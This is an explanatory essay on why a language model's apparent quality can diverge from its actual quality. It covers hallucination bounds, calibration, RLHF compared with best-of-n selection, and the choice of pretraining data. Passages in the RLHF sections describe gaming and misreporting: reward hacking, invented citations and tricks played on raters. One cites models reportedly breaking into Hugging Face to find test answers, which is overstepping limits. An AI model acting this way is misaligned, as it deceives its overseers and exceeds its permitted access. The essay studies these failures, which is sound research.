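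### When prediction is harder than writing

Yudkowsky's main point is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The writer of a line might pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. The model is given 8,633 first and has to factor it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the primes have several hundred digits. He also points out that people make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular person's next mistake takes a detailed understanding of that person. An actor who could reproduce someone's mistakes exactly would not have to be equally careless.

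In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky was answering the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Some readers objected to his further remark that the model's task is harder than being a human. One commenter called this a type error, because people also predict what they will see and hear, and neither task has an upper limit. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to reject the claim that human ability limits the model's.

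That narrower claim seems right. When a model can't predict all of a text, training still improves its predictions of the parts it can, which are often the form. Suppose the training text includes lists of large numbers, each followed by its two factors. A model that can't factor large numbers can still learn that each line ends with two odd numbers of a certain length. When it writes its own list, nearly every line may be wrong even though they all look right. The people who wrote the original lists made few mistakes because they started with the factors and multiplied them.

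Such errors can look unlike anything in the training text. Another commenter describes ChatGPT writing in a chess analysis that the queen had been captured when it was still on the board, then choosing further moves on that basis. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024, gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3 in ten trials. A person who can spell the word wouldn't do this. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. So errors that come from limited ability can disappear as ability grows. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect this, because better prediction keeps lowering the loss beyond the human level.

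### Facts that no skill can recover

Greater ability doesn't help with facts that can't be worked out from general knowledge, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will get some such facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. The model can take this test through its own probabilities. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

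err ≥ 2·err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV is its rate of wrong answers on the test, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes the statements that pass and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

Since the test is half training text and half errors, 2·err_IIV equals the share of training text that fails plus the share of errors that pass. Every error that passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors that pass is no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of training text that fails differs by at most δ from the probability that the model writes a failing statement. That probability includes failing errors, which count towards err, and failing valid statements, which add at most |V|/|E|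 in total because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these terms gives the bound 2·err_IIV ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

For birthdays, the correction |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all the passing statements by a common factor, and training would normally find such an easy improvement. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones.

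How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the text itself. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will belong to people whose birthday never appeared. A model that gives a date as often as human writers do will have to guess these birthdays, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

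With N training examples and a share sr of facts seen once, the full result for birthdays is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. For sr = 20% and N = 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With only a million examples they subtract about 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker. The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent, and that there is only one way to write each of them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be written in several ways or the training text itself contains mistakes.

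This is a counterexample to the hope that if a model imitates human text closely, its apparent quality will track its actual quality as it does in human writing. Every birthday in the human text is correct, but about a fifth of the model's are wrong, and both appear in the same kind of sentence. A model that matched the human distribution perfectly would make no errors, but learning to do so would take a prohibitive amount of text. Models seldom err on facts that the training text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday, so a stated birthday deserves less trust when the person is obscure.

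"Valid" also has a narrow meaning in this line of work. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala, in an earlier paper, define a fact as anything the source of the training text might contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a truth that Wikipedia lacks, but not when it repeated Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 proof avoids the second problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors.

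The bound still allows finished products that don't invent facts. A model that output "I don't know" for every unfamiliar person would make no such errors, but it would no longer match its training text, and δ would be large. Later training could teach this behaviour. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because developers want high benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

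### The reply from calibration

People who trust pretraining can answer that base models carry good information about their own reliability. The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts plot the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer on multiple-choice questions against how often such answers were right. The two agreed closely before post-training and clearly less well after reinforcement learning. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

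Multiple choice is a special case because a single letter is the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are also calibrated over the meanings of free answers. The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models and sampled 50 answers to each question.

The paper also explains why prediction should produce calibration. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its top answer on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we score only whether the top answer is right, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should make this correction if the model can anticipate, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

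The researchers tested that condition by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own answers. The models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated. The condition usually fails when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. This explains why base models are underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, the most common final answer was nearly always right, but too few of the 50 attempts reached it for the model's confidence to match that accuracy.

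One study found that a base model's accuracy made no difference to its calibration, but the type of later training did. Of the three versions of Mistral 7B it compared, the one with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the prediction loss, was still fairly well calibrated. The version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, was far worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

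Post-training doesn't always damage calibration, however. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than the base versions at every size and on all three of its measures of confidence. Different measures and questions may explain part of the disagreement with studies that found damage.

When post-training harms calibration, a base model can help repair it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to correct the confidence of GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Other researchers change the reward so that training no longer favours overconfidence.

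### What one answer tells a reader

None of this shows that a reader can tell good outputs from bad ones. In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them, it gives its most common answer 90% of the time, and that answer is right for 90 of the questions. On the other 100, it gives its most common answer 50% of the time, and that answer is right for 50. The model is perfectly calibrated. A reader who sees only the most common answer to each question, always in the same assured tone, can expect 140 of the 200 (70%) to be right but can't tell which questions belong to the weaker half. Someone who draws 50 answers per question can easily tell the halves apart by how often the most common answer appears.

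A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, it could give every answer a confidence of 70% and be right 70% of the time, but its confidence would be no help in choosing between answers. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in this example would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Post-trained Qwen3 improved on both AUROC and calibration.

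The birthday example shows how a calibrated model can still produce convincing falsehoods. For a person missing from its training text, a well-calibrated model correctly gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. But the model writes only one date, and "Her birthday is 7 March" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 0.3% or 99%. Calibration is one of the premises from which Kalai and colleagues derive their bound.

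Sampling many answers may not expose a popular misconception, because a model could repeat it in nearly all of 50 attempts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* exempts TruthfulQA from its prediction, since questions that people often get wrong aren't typical of the pretraining text.

The confidence a model states in words or numbers is part of an answer's apparent quality, because readers see it. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data, compared stated confidence with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, stated an average confidence of 93% and got 8.0% right. Its successor o3, from 2025, stated 55% and got 20.3% right, which narrowed the gap from 85 percentage points to about 35. Both models had been through extensive reward training, so these results show little about pretraining alone, and very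 hard questions make overconfidence more likely. Answers would still need checking even if calibration improved. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which again uses a base model to correct a post-trained one, warns that better calibration may make users trust answers that are still wrong.

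## The view that optimising a reward drives appearance and quality apart

People who see the reward as the main danger expect reward training to produce worse answers than picking the best-looking of many samples, even when the answers look equally good. Picking relies on whatever link between appearance and quality the model already has, while training strengthens anything that raises the score.

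### Selecting outputs or changing the model

A discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, contains a compact version of this argument. It began with *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, in which Buck Shlegeris (2022) wrote that RLHF didn't seem worse than other ways of making a language model useful, such as choosing the prompt carefully, or having the model generate 100 outputs and letting a second model pick the best. Shlegeris knew that many readers disagreed, but he had heard no argument he found compelling. A commenter called davidad replied with a four-step argument.

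1. Human feedback has systematic errors. For example, raters approve of an invented answer that looks well reasoned much more often than of "I don't know".
2. Pretraining preserves some of the correlations in internet text between the features raters go by, such as looking well reasoned, and the features they care about, such as agreeing with other known facts.
3. Reinforcement learning breaks these correlations, because it pushes only on the features that raters go by.
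4. Selecting among finished outputs keeps the correlations, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the qualities raters thought they were choosing.

Shlegeris agreed with the first two steps and was unsure about the others. The claim about selection is easy to defend for moderate scores, since best-of-n sampling leaves E[q | s] unchanged. It is less obvious why reinforcement learning should break the correlations. Erik Jenner, another commenter, suggested that a model may have partly separate internal processes for making an answer true and for making it appealing. Training changes the model's parameters, so it can strengthen the second process without changing the first. This would be a causal Goodhart failure, which selection can't cause because it doesn't alter the model.

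### A model with three components

Sam Marks turned the idea into a worked example with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. His imaginary model has three components. One produces a quantity a that makes an output both true and persuasive. Another produces b, which adds truth without affecting persuasiveness, and the last produces c, which adds persuasiveness without affecting truth. The model mixes them with weights α, β and γ, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one. An output's truth T and persuasiveness P are

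T = αa + βb and P = αa + γc.

The quantities a, b and c vary independently from output to output and are normally distributed, with means μA, μB and μC and variances σA², σB² and σC². The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness, so T corresponds to q and P to s.

When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one is a straight line in the other, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the quantity we know. T and P have only αa in common, so their covariance is α²σA². The variance of P is α²σA² + γ²σC². This gives

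E[T | P = p] = αμA + βμB + k(p − αμA − γμC), where k = α²σA² / (α²σA² + γ²σC²).

The slope k is positive whenever α is above zero, so more persuasive outputs are also truer on average.

Suppose that α, β and γ are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, that a and b have a mean of 1 and c a mean of 2, and that all three variances are 1. The original model's outputs then have an average persuasiveness of 1.1 and an average truth of 0.7. The slope is 0.25/0.34, or about 0.735, so outputs with P = 2 have an expected truth of 0.7 + 0.735 × 0.9, or about 1.36. Keeping the most persuasive of ten outputs raises average persuasiveness to about 2.

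Now suppose that reward training changes only the components' weights. With these numbers, average persuasiveness is α + 2γ, which is highest when all the weight is on c. Persuasiveness then averages 2, as it did under selection, but truth is 0.

Training can also give a higher average truth than selection in this example. If component a had a mean of 2.1 instead of 1, training would put all the weight on a, and truth and persuasiveness would both average 2.1. Selecting outputs with P = 2.1 from the original mixture would give an average truth of about 1.58. The effect of training depends on which component adds the most persuasiveness per unit of weight, and this is determined by the components' averages. It can't be inferred from the correlation between T and P in the original outputs, because that correlation depends on how much the components vary.

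Marks also used the example to explain why developers might choose training anyway. If c had a mean of 6, training would bring average persuasiveness to 6. Only about one in nine billion of the original model's outputs would be that persuasive, so selection would be safer but would require far too many samples.

### What a more flexible model would do

Shlegeris had already replied to davidad that developers usually train with a KL penalty. Ideally, this training makes each output's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/b), where r is the output's reward and b is the strength of the penalty. He saw no general reason for this to cause more causal Goodhart problems than best-of-n sampling.

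The numbers in Marks's example support this reply. If a model could represent any distribution, penalised training would multiply the probability of each output by exp(P/b). For normal distributions, this raises average persuasiveness by the variance of P divided by b, and average truth by the covariance of T and P divided by b. Average truth therefore rises with average persuasiveness along the same line as under selection. With b = 0.38, persuasiveness averages 2 and truth averages 1.36.

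| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| Keeping the best of ten outputs | 2.0 | 1.36 |
| Penalised training of a fully flexible model | 2.0 | 1.36 |
| Training that changes only the three weights | 2.0 | 0 |

As Paul Christiano pointed out in the thread, the difference between the last two rows comes entirely from what the model can represent. Marks's model can't become more truthful and more persuasive at once, because its weights have to add up to one, and selection does better only because it picks from many samples. Christiano argued that under a KL penalty, only such a limit can make training and selection differ. Without a penalty, the difference depends on the details of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, though he thought training and selection were quite similar in practice.

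Marks replied that the more important limit is that his model can only mix three fixed distributions. He suspected that real networks have a similar problem, since multiplying every probability by exp(r/b) may give a strange distribution that a network can't approximate well. He was least comfortable with the rule that the weights add up to one, because he didn't know how far one ability in a real model grows at the expense of another. If each weight could instead rise to 1 independently, training would raise both α and γ to 1 and leave β unchanged. Truth would then average 1.2, which is higher than before training.

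Even a flexible model might not find the solution that the penalty favours. Jenner described two correlated scores and compared selecting for one of them with shifting its average by changing the model. Suppose the scores are appearance and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Choosing the best-looking of 1,000 outputs raises appearance by about 3.2 and quality by about 1.6. Training could raise appearance by the same amount and leave quality unchanged. That change has a KL divergence of about 7.0 nats, whereas raising quality by 1.6 as well has a divergence of only 5.2. The penalty therefore favours the change that also improves quality, but with b = 0.1 the advantage is worth less than 0.2 points of reward. If gradient descent reaches the appearance-only change more easily, a small penalty may not prevent it.

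Another commenter noted that the formula assumes the model learns the right score for every possible output. In practice, the model gets scores for only a sample of outputs during training, and what it learns about the others depends on how it generalises. Two models that write exactly the same texts before this training could generalise differently from the same scores.

Marks thought his example was mainly useful for expressing the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities according to how much they cause high reward, whereas selection depends only on how they correlate with it. He doubted that the example explained the over-optimisation in RLHF experiments, because researchers also find over-optimisation with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

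The causal idea has lasted longer than the example. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* builds on a causal graph that Shlegeris drew. Its principle is that we should expect an AI system to have patterns of thought that cause behaviour that leads training to select those patterns. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of this process, and a comment on it adds that training may also favour patterns that can improve their reward quickly. If so, training could favour a way of looking good even if it initially earns less reward than being good, as long as the model gets better at it faster.

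### How far selection can go

Jenner doubted that selection would remain safer than training if developers pushed it as far. Strong selection, like training, can reach scores at which appearance stops being a guide to quality. For instance, raters may prefer simple answers because they feel more confident judging them, and the simplest answer that looks good may tend to be false. He wondered whether selection seems safe only because nobody selects hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. A commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that reinforcement learning regularly finds outputs so unlikely under the starting model that selection would need about ten trillion draws to match it. He didn't think selecting from that many draws would clearly be safe either.

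In reply to Jenner, davidad said he expected some of the answers that raters like best to be among the most useful. But even if such answers exist, selection will usually return something else if they are rare among the highest-rated ones. Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought selection might even be more prone to extremal failures than training. Selection can get high scores only from increasingly unusual outputs, whereas training can change how the model produces its answers.

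Unlike training, best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing it. If one output in 100,000 contains a serious deception, best-of-ten can raise the rate to at most one in 10,000, however highly the grader scores the deception.

LawrenceC gave an example in which this makes a large difference. It has a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one faulty sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Someone who samples only sentences with a reward above 99 has about a one in 10,000 chance of drawing the faulty one. With penalised training, the faulty sentence makes up about half of the trained model's output even when b = 7,200, while the best ordinary sentences are only 1.4% more likely than the worst. A larger b would suppress the faulty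 sentence, but then training would have almost no effect on the others. LawrenceC noted that capping extreme rewards avoids the problem, so a developer who expects such errors can protect against them.

Other methods fall between selection and reinforcement learning. *Take 13*, a short essay by Charlie Steiner from December 2022, recommends putting each text's human rating at its start and training a model to predict the rated texts. The developer can then begin a prompt with a high rating, and the model continues with the kind of text that tends to receive it. If people regularly write text that earns that rating, the result should exploit raters' biases less than the highest-scoring answer would. It should also keep more variety, which is useful when someone wants several suggestions. Steiner concedes that the method still exploits raters somewhat, and more so at more extreme ratings. Performance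 also tends to be worse than with RLHF, because predicting text for every rating is a harder task.

### Mistakes that raters do not notice

Experiments on over-optimisation usually compare a reward model with a more trusted score. In the thread, davidad said he worried about a different gap, between the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a person clicks and the verdict that a whole research group would reach with unlimited time. He distinguished both from the score a model learns to predict. Of the three, the research group's verdict is the closest to actual quality.

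The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2024), called a reward model "just a vibe check" because it gives high scores to the kinds of answer that raters tend to like, whether or not those answers solve the problem. He said that developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to exploit the reward model. In a board game, by contrast, the reward can be winning, which is the actual goal. Karpathy asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

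Karpathy also said that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with actual rewards working for language models at scale in an open domain. Developers have since made heavy use of rewards based on checking answers in mathematics and programming, so his remark no longer describes those fields well. Jokes and summaries still have no measure of success as clear as winning a game.

In the comments on Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a reader took over the part of the pessimist, Doomimir, and developed the worry about raters, warning that he wouldn't necessarily say everything Doomimir says. Simplicia, the optimist, had argued that a model which stays close to internet text is less likely to exploit its raters. Doomimir thinks pretraining may have the opposite effect, because people make predictable mistakes and the internet contains a great deal of information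 about them. For example, a person might label a picture of anything as an apple if the picture also contains an offer of $100 for doing so. A model that has read enough human writing can easily learn this, and reward training then favours using that knowledge.

Simplicia asks why GPT-4 doesn't threaten or bribe its raters if it can think of doing so. Doomimir answers that this would rarely work, since raters know the model is unlikely to hurt or pay them. He recalls a Boy Scouts exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. Only two people succeeded, one by handing over a real dollar and the other by tricking his partner into believing the exercise had ended. Doomimir expects reward training to teach the model similar tricks, which work only if the rater doesn't notice them.

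He gives several examples of failures that ratings would miss.

- Raters believe a common falsehood. The model may have learned the truth from scientific papers, but it gets a higher reward for repeating the falsehood.
- Nobody has time to look up the sources an answer cites. Detailed citations sound good, so the model learns to invent them.
- A recommendation works well at first but does great harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. Raters score the answer as soon as they have read it.
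- A product or activity sounds fun, but most people don't enjoy it much. Raters reward the suggestion because they expect to like it.

In all these cases, new human ratings would suggest that everything was going well. Doomimir therefore objects when Simplicia cites an experiment on summaries in which human preferences exposed the faults of a reward model. Such a test can reveal where the reward model departs from the raters, but not where the raters are wrong. He thinks a useful experiment needs a better judge than the one that supplied the training labels. His example is an OpenAI study in which a weaker model labelled the training data and the researchers checked the results against answers known to be right.

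Simplicia replies that the outcome depends on how a model generalises from its ratings, which she doesn't think philosophy can settle in advance. She uses a distinction Christiano made in 2015. A program trained to label videos might have learned to predict which label a person would choose, so that the offer of $100 would affect its labels too, or it might have learned what apples look like, so that the offer would make no difference. Simplicia thinks current language models are more like the second program. She also argues that RLHF makes a model repeat the kinds of behaviour that earned reward in the past, rather than search for whatever would earn the most. By analogy, she avoids heroin because she doesn't want to become an addict, even though taking it would reinforce the habit. A model that has learned to be honest might likewise not look for dishonest ways to get reward.

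Simplicia also finds it reassuring that researchers can study these models and correct them before they become dangerous. Another commenter adds that the claim about pretraining means little without numbers, because pretraining could make raters easier to exploit while most answers remained sound.

Her reply works better for some of Doomimir's examples than for others. A developer can easily look up a sample of citations and penalise the invented ones. The developer can't do the same for advice that goes wrong after thirty years, and may have no reason to suspect it. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the task, and on whether anyone can feasibly measure q.

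### Training on tasks the model usually fails

In 2026, *We need to RL less* argued that too much reinforcement learning causes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. The post connects this problem to the difficulty of the training tasks. A model learns most from tasks at the edge of its ability, which it will probably fail on one attempt but solve at least once in 64. The post argues that training on such tasks removes good habits that don't raise the score, because the tasks leave no room for them. It suggests using easier tasks, which the model solves in about four attempts on average.

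Task difficulty could matter even if the grader is equally easy to fool on every task. Suppose a model finds a dishonest shortcut on 1% of its attempts, whatever the task. If it also solves the task honestly on 25% of attempts, shortcuts account for about 4% of the rewarded attempts. If it solves the task honestly on only one attempt in 64, they account for about 39%. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of honest work on hard tasks even before training, and training then reinforces the shortcuts along with the honest solutions.

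*We need to RL less* cites recent incidents as evidence, including one in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answer to a test. These incidents show models pursuing a score in ways nobody wanted, but they don't show that hard training tasks were the cause. One commenter asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks a model solves about 25% of the time with training on tasks it solves about 1.5% of the time, and nobody in the discussion named such a study. The comparison would have to account for how much the model learns, because developers might need many more easy tasks to get the same ability. Another commenter asked what would make up for the lost capability. The post's author replied that less reward hacking might make a model more useful in practice, but didn't know whether the gain would be large enough.

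The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related argument that puts more weight on where a model's abilities come from. He expects models to pick up human patterns of behaviour along with the abilities they learn by imitation, and a ruthless pursuit of the score along with those they learn from reward. He thinks current models still get most of their abilities from imitation, so more reinforcement learning should gradually dilute the human patterns.

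People disagree about how far reward optimisation has already driven appearance and quality apart. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that models in everyday use don't behave as if they were always pursuing reward, since a model that did would be less trustworthy and less ethical than the ones people use. One commenter replies that the evidence from successive models increasingly suggests the opposite. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind, since a model has little to gain from a shortcut when the request is easy.

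## How the choice of pretraining data matters

If a model trained to imitate human text picks up that text's link between apparent and actual quality, developers can change the link by changing the text. But if the model mainly learns what good writing looks like, better text may improve how its outputs look more than how reliable they are. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas by training similar models on different text. Three effects are easy to confuse in the results: how often good text occurs, whether the model can tell good sources from bad ones, and whether appearance predicts quality within a single source.

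### Two sources with equal polish

Suppose a model learns from an encyclopaedia and a content farm, a website that publishes cheap articles to attract visitors. Their articles are equally polished, but 90% of the encyclopaedia's are accurate and only 50% of the content farm's. If each supplies half of the training text and the model imitates both perfectly, 70% of its articles will be accurate. That figure rises to 82% if the encyclopaedia supplies four-fifths of the text and falls to 58% if it supplies one-fifth, but the model's articles are equally polished in all three cases.

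Each source's share of the training data matters much less if the developer puts the source's name before each training article. A user can then start a prompt with the encyclopaedia's name and get articles that are 90% accurate whatever the mixture, as long as the encyclopaedia supplies enough text for the model to learn from.

Deleting the content farm's articles would also give 90% accuracy, if a filter could identify them. A filter that removes 80% of them, and 10% of the encyclopaedia's articles by mistake, raises accuracy from 70% to about 83%. A filter based on polish can't separate the two sources at all.

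The third effect appears when polish varies. Suppose 80% of the encyclopaedia's articles are polished but only 20% of the content farm's, and polish is unrelated to accuracy within either source.

| Training text | Accuracy of polished articles | Accuracy of plain articles |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources in equal shares | 82% | 58% |
| Encyclopaedia only | 90% | 90% |
| Encyclopaedia only, if its editors mostly check the articles they polish | 95% | 70% |

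In the mixed text, polish predicts accuracy only because it indicates the source. Deleting the content farm makes the articles more accurate but removes this connection, so a weaker link between polish and accuracy after filtering isn't always bad. Polish still predicts accuracy after filtering only if the two are also linked within the encyclopaedia, as in the last row.

All these figures apply only if the model is as accurate as its sources. It will usually be less accurate on rare facts, such as strangers' birthdays.

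### Marking text as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of labels. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens each. For one task, a classifier scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity, roughly rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, and began with the "good" marker when they sampled from the finished model. Charlie Steiner had recommended something very similar in *Take 13*.

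The labels cut the average probability of toxicity in the samples from 1.41% to 0.11%. The researchers also tried dropping the lowest-scoring documents and training repeatedly on the rest. This filtering worked well too, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method, judging by how far the models' predictions moved from GPT-3's.

The classifier that labelled the training text also scored the samples, so these results are about apparent quality. In the programming task, apparent quality improved while actual quality usually fell. The labels came from a program that checks whether Python code follows the official style guide. Training on them reduced style violations, but the model solved fewer problems than an ordinarily trained one on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with unit tests. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when each model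 had 100 attempts at a problem. The labels contained no information about whether the code worked, so it isn't surprising that they improved only its style.

Labels worked better when they were there from the start. In a task about leaking personal information, the model that had labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for one that had them only in the second half. The difference was larger under attack, when another language model searched for prompts that would cause leaks. The fully labelled model scored as badly after ten rounds of searching as a model with late labels did after one, though the attacks were still getting more successful after ten rounds.

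### Telling the model where a text came from

A label can also name the source and leave the model to learn how good that source is. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's website address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without the addresses averaged 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

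The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens was clearly better at predicting new text than the labelled model, but their benchmark averages were equal. This comparison is slight evidence against the expectation that closer imitation improves the quality of a model's answers, though both models were far from perfect imitators.

Putting an address in the prompt also affected the labelled model's answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia website. Benchmark answers are right or wrong, so these scores do measure actual quality. This second effect supports the idea that a model learns something about the reliability of different sources and not just their style.

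The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A trivia site's address may help mainly by indicating that the text is a quiz. The researchers invented addresses to suit each benchmark in their main tests, and these helped too, although no training document came from them, so the model must have responded partly to the words in the address. The experiment also didn't test whether good-looking answers from one source were right more often than poor-looking ones, so it doesn't show whether the third effect occurs.

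For general training, the address doesn't need to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. Grouping documents by source seems to be enough, and the model can learn what the documents in a group have in common.

Training with source labels can also make a model worse at recognising a source when the label is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this with artificial languages generated by known rules. After a short prompt with no label, models trained with labels inferred the text's hidden properties less accurately than models trained without them. With longer prompts they caught up, and they did better on downstream tasks. Many real prompts are short and don't name a source, so an ordinary user may get little of the benefit seen in tests that supply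 the source's address.

### When removing bad text backfires

Removing bad text from pretraining data can make a model worse, so the frequency of good text isn't all that matters. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. All the models then had the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

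After that fine-tuning, nearly all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so a tester would have seen hardly any difference between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models once more, on school mathematics. Fine-tuning on harmless material like this often weakens a model's learned refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
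|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Also with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Also with educational texts about why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| Also with warning tags in unsafe text | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest text did badly because it had never seen harmful material and hadn't learned how to respond to it. The later rows all add material that presents harmful content as harmful. Timing also mattered. When they added the warning tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of the requests succeeded.

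The experiment measured whether a model complied with a request, not the quality of its answers. It is still one of the clearer examples of a gap between appearance and reality, because models that looked equally safe differed greatly after a small, benign change.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added bad text on purpose. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance. An automatic rater scored the models' writing for toxicity from 0 to 100.

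| Toxicity score | Filtered text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

As expected, the 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity much easier to remove, both with DPO and with steering, which here means shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with less toxic text. With steering, the benefit was greatest at about 10% 4chan text, and larger amounts made the result worse. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was small (37.6 compared with 39.3).

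Li and colleagues' explanation is that when a model has seen little toxic text, its internal representation of toxicity overlaps with its representations of other things, so trying to suppress toxicity affects them too. In support of this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text than from that of a model trained without it. Stronger steering reduced the toxicity score to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

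A program judged toxicity from the text alone, so its scores measure apparent quality. Toxicity is an easy case because rudeness is mostly visible in the text. A false statement in a calm tone is much harder to detect. The same reasoning might apply to false statements, so a model that had read many of them marked as false might be easier to train towards truth. Li and colleagues suggest testing other features that developers usually filter out, but they studied only toxicity.

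Both results fit the two-source example if harmful text is the bad source. Deleting it raises the good source's share of the data, but also removes the contrast the model could use to learn to tell the sources apart. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes evidence that harmful pretraining text sometimes improves and sometimes reduces the safety of the finished system.

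### Adding examples of good behaviour

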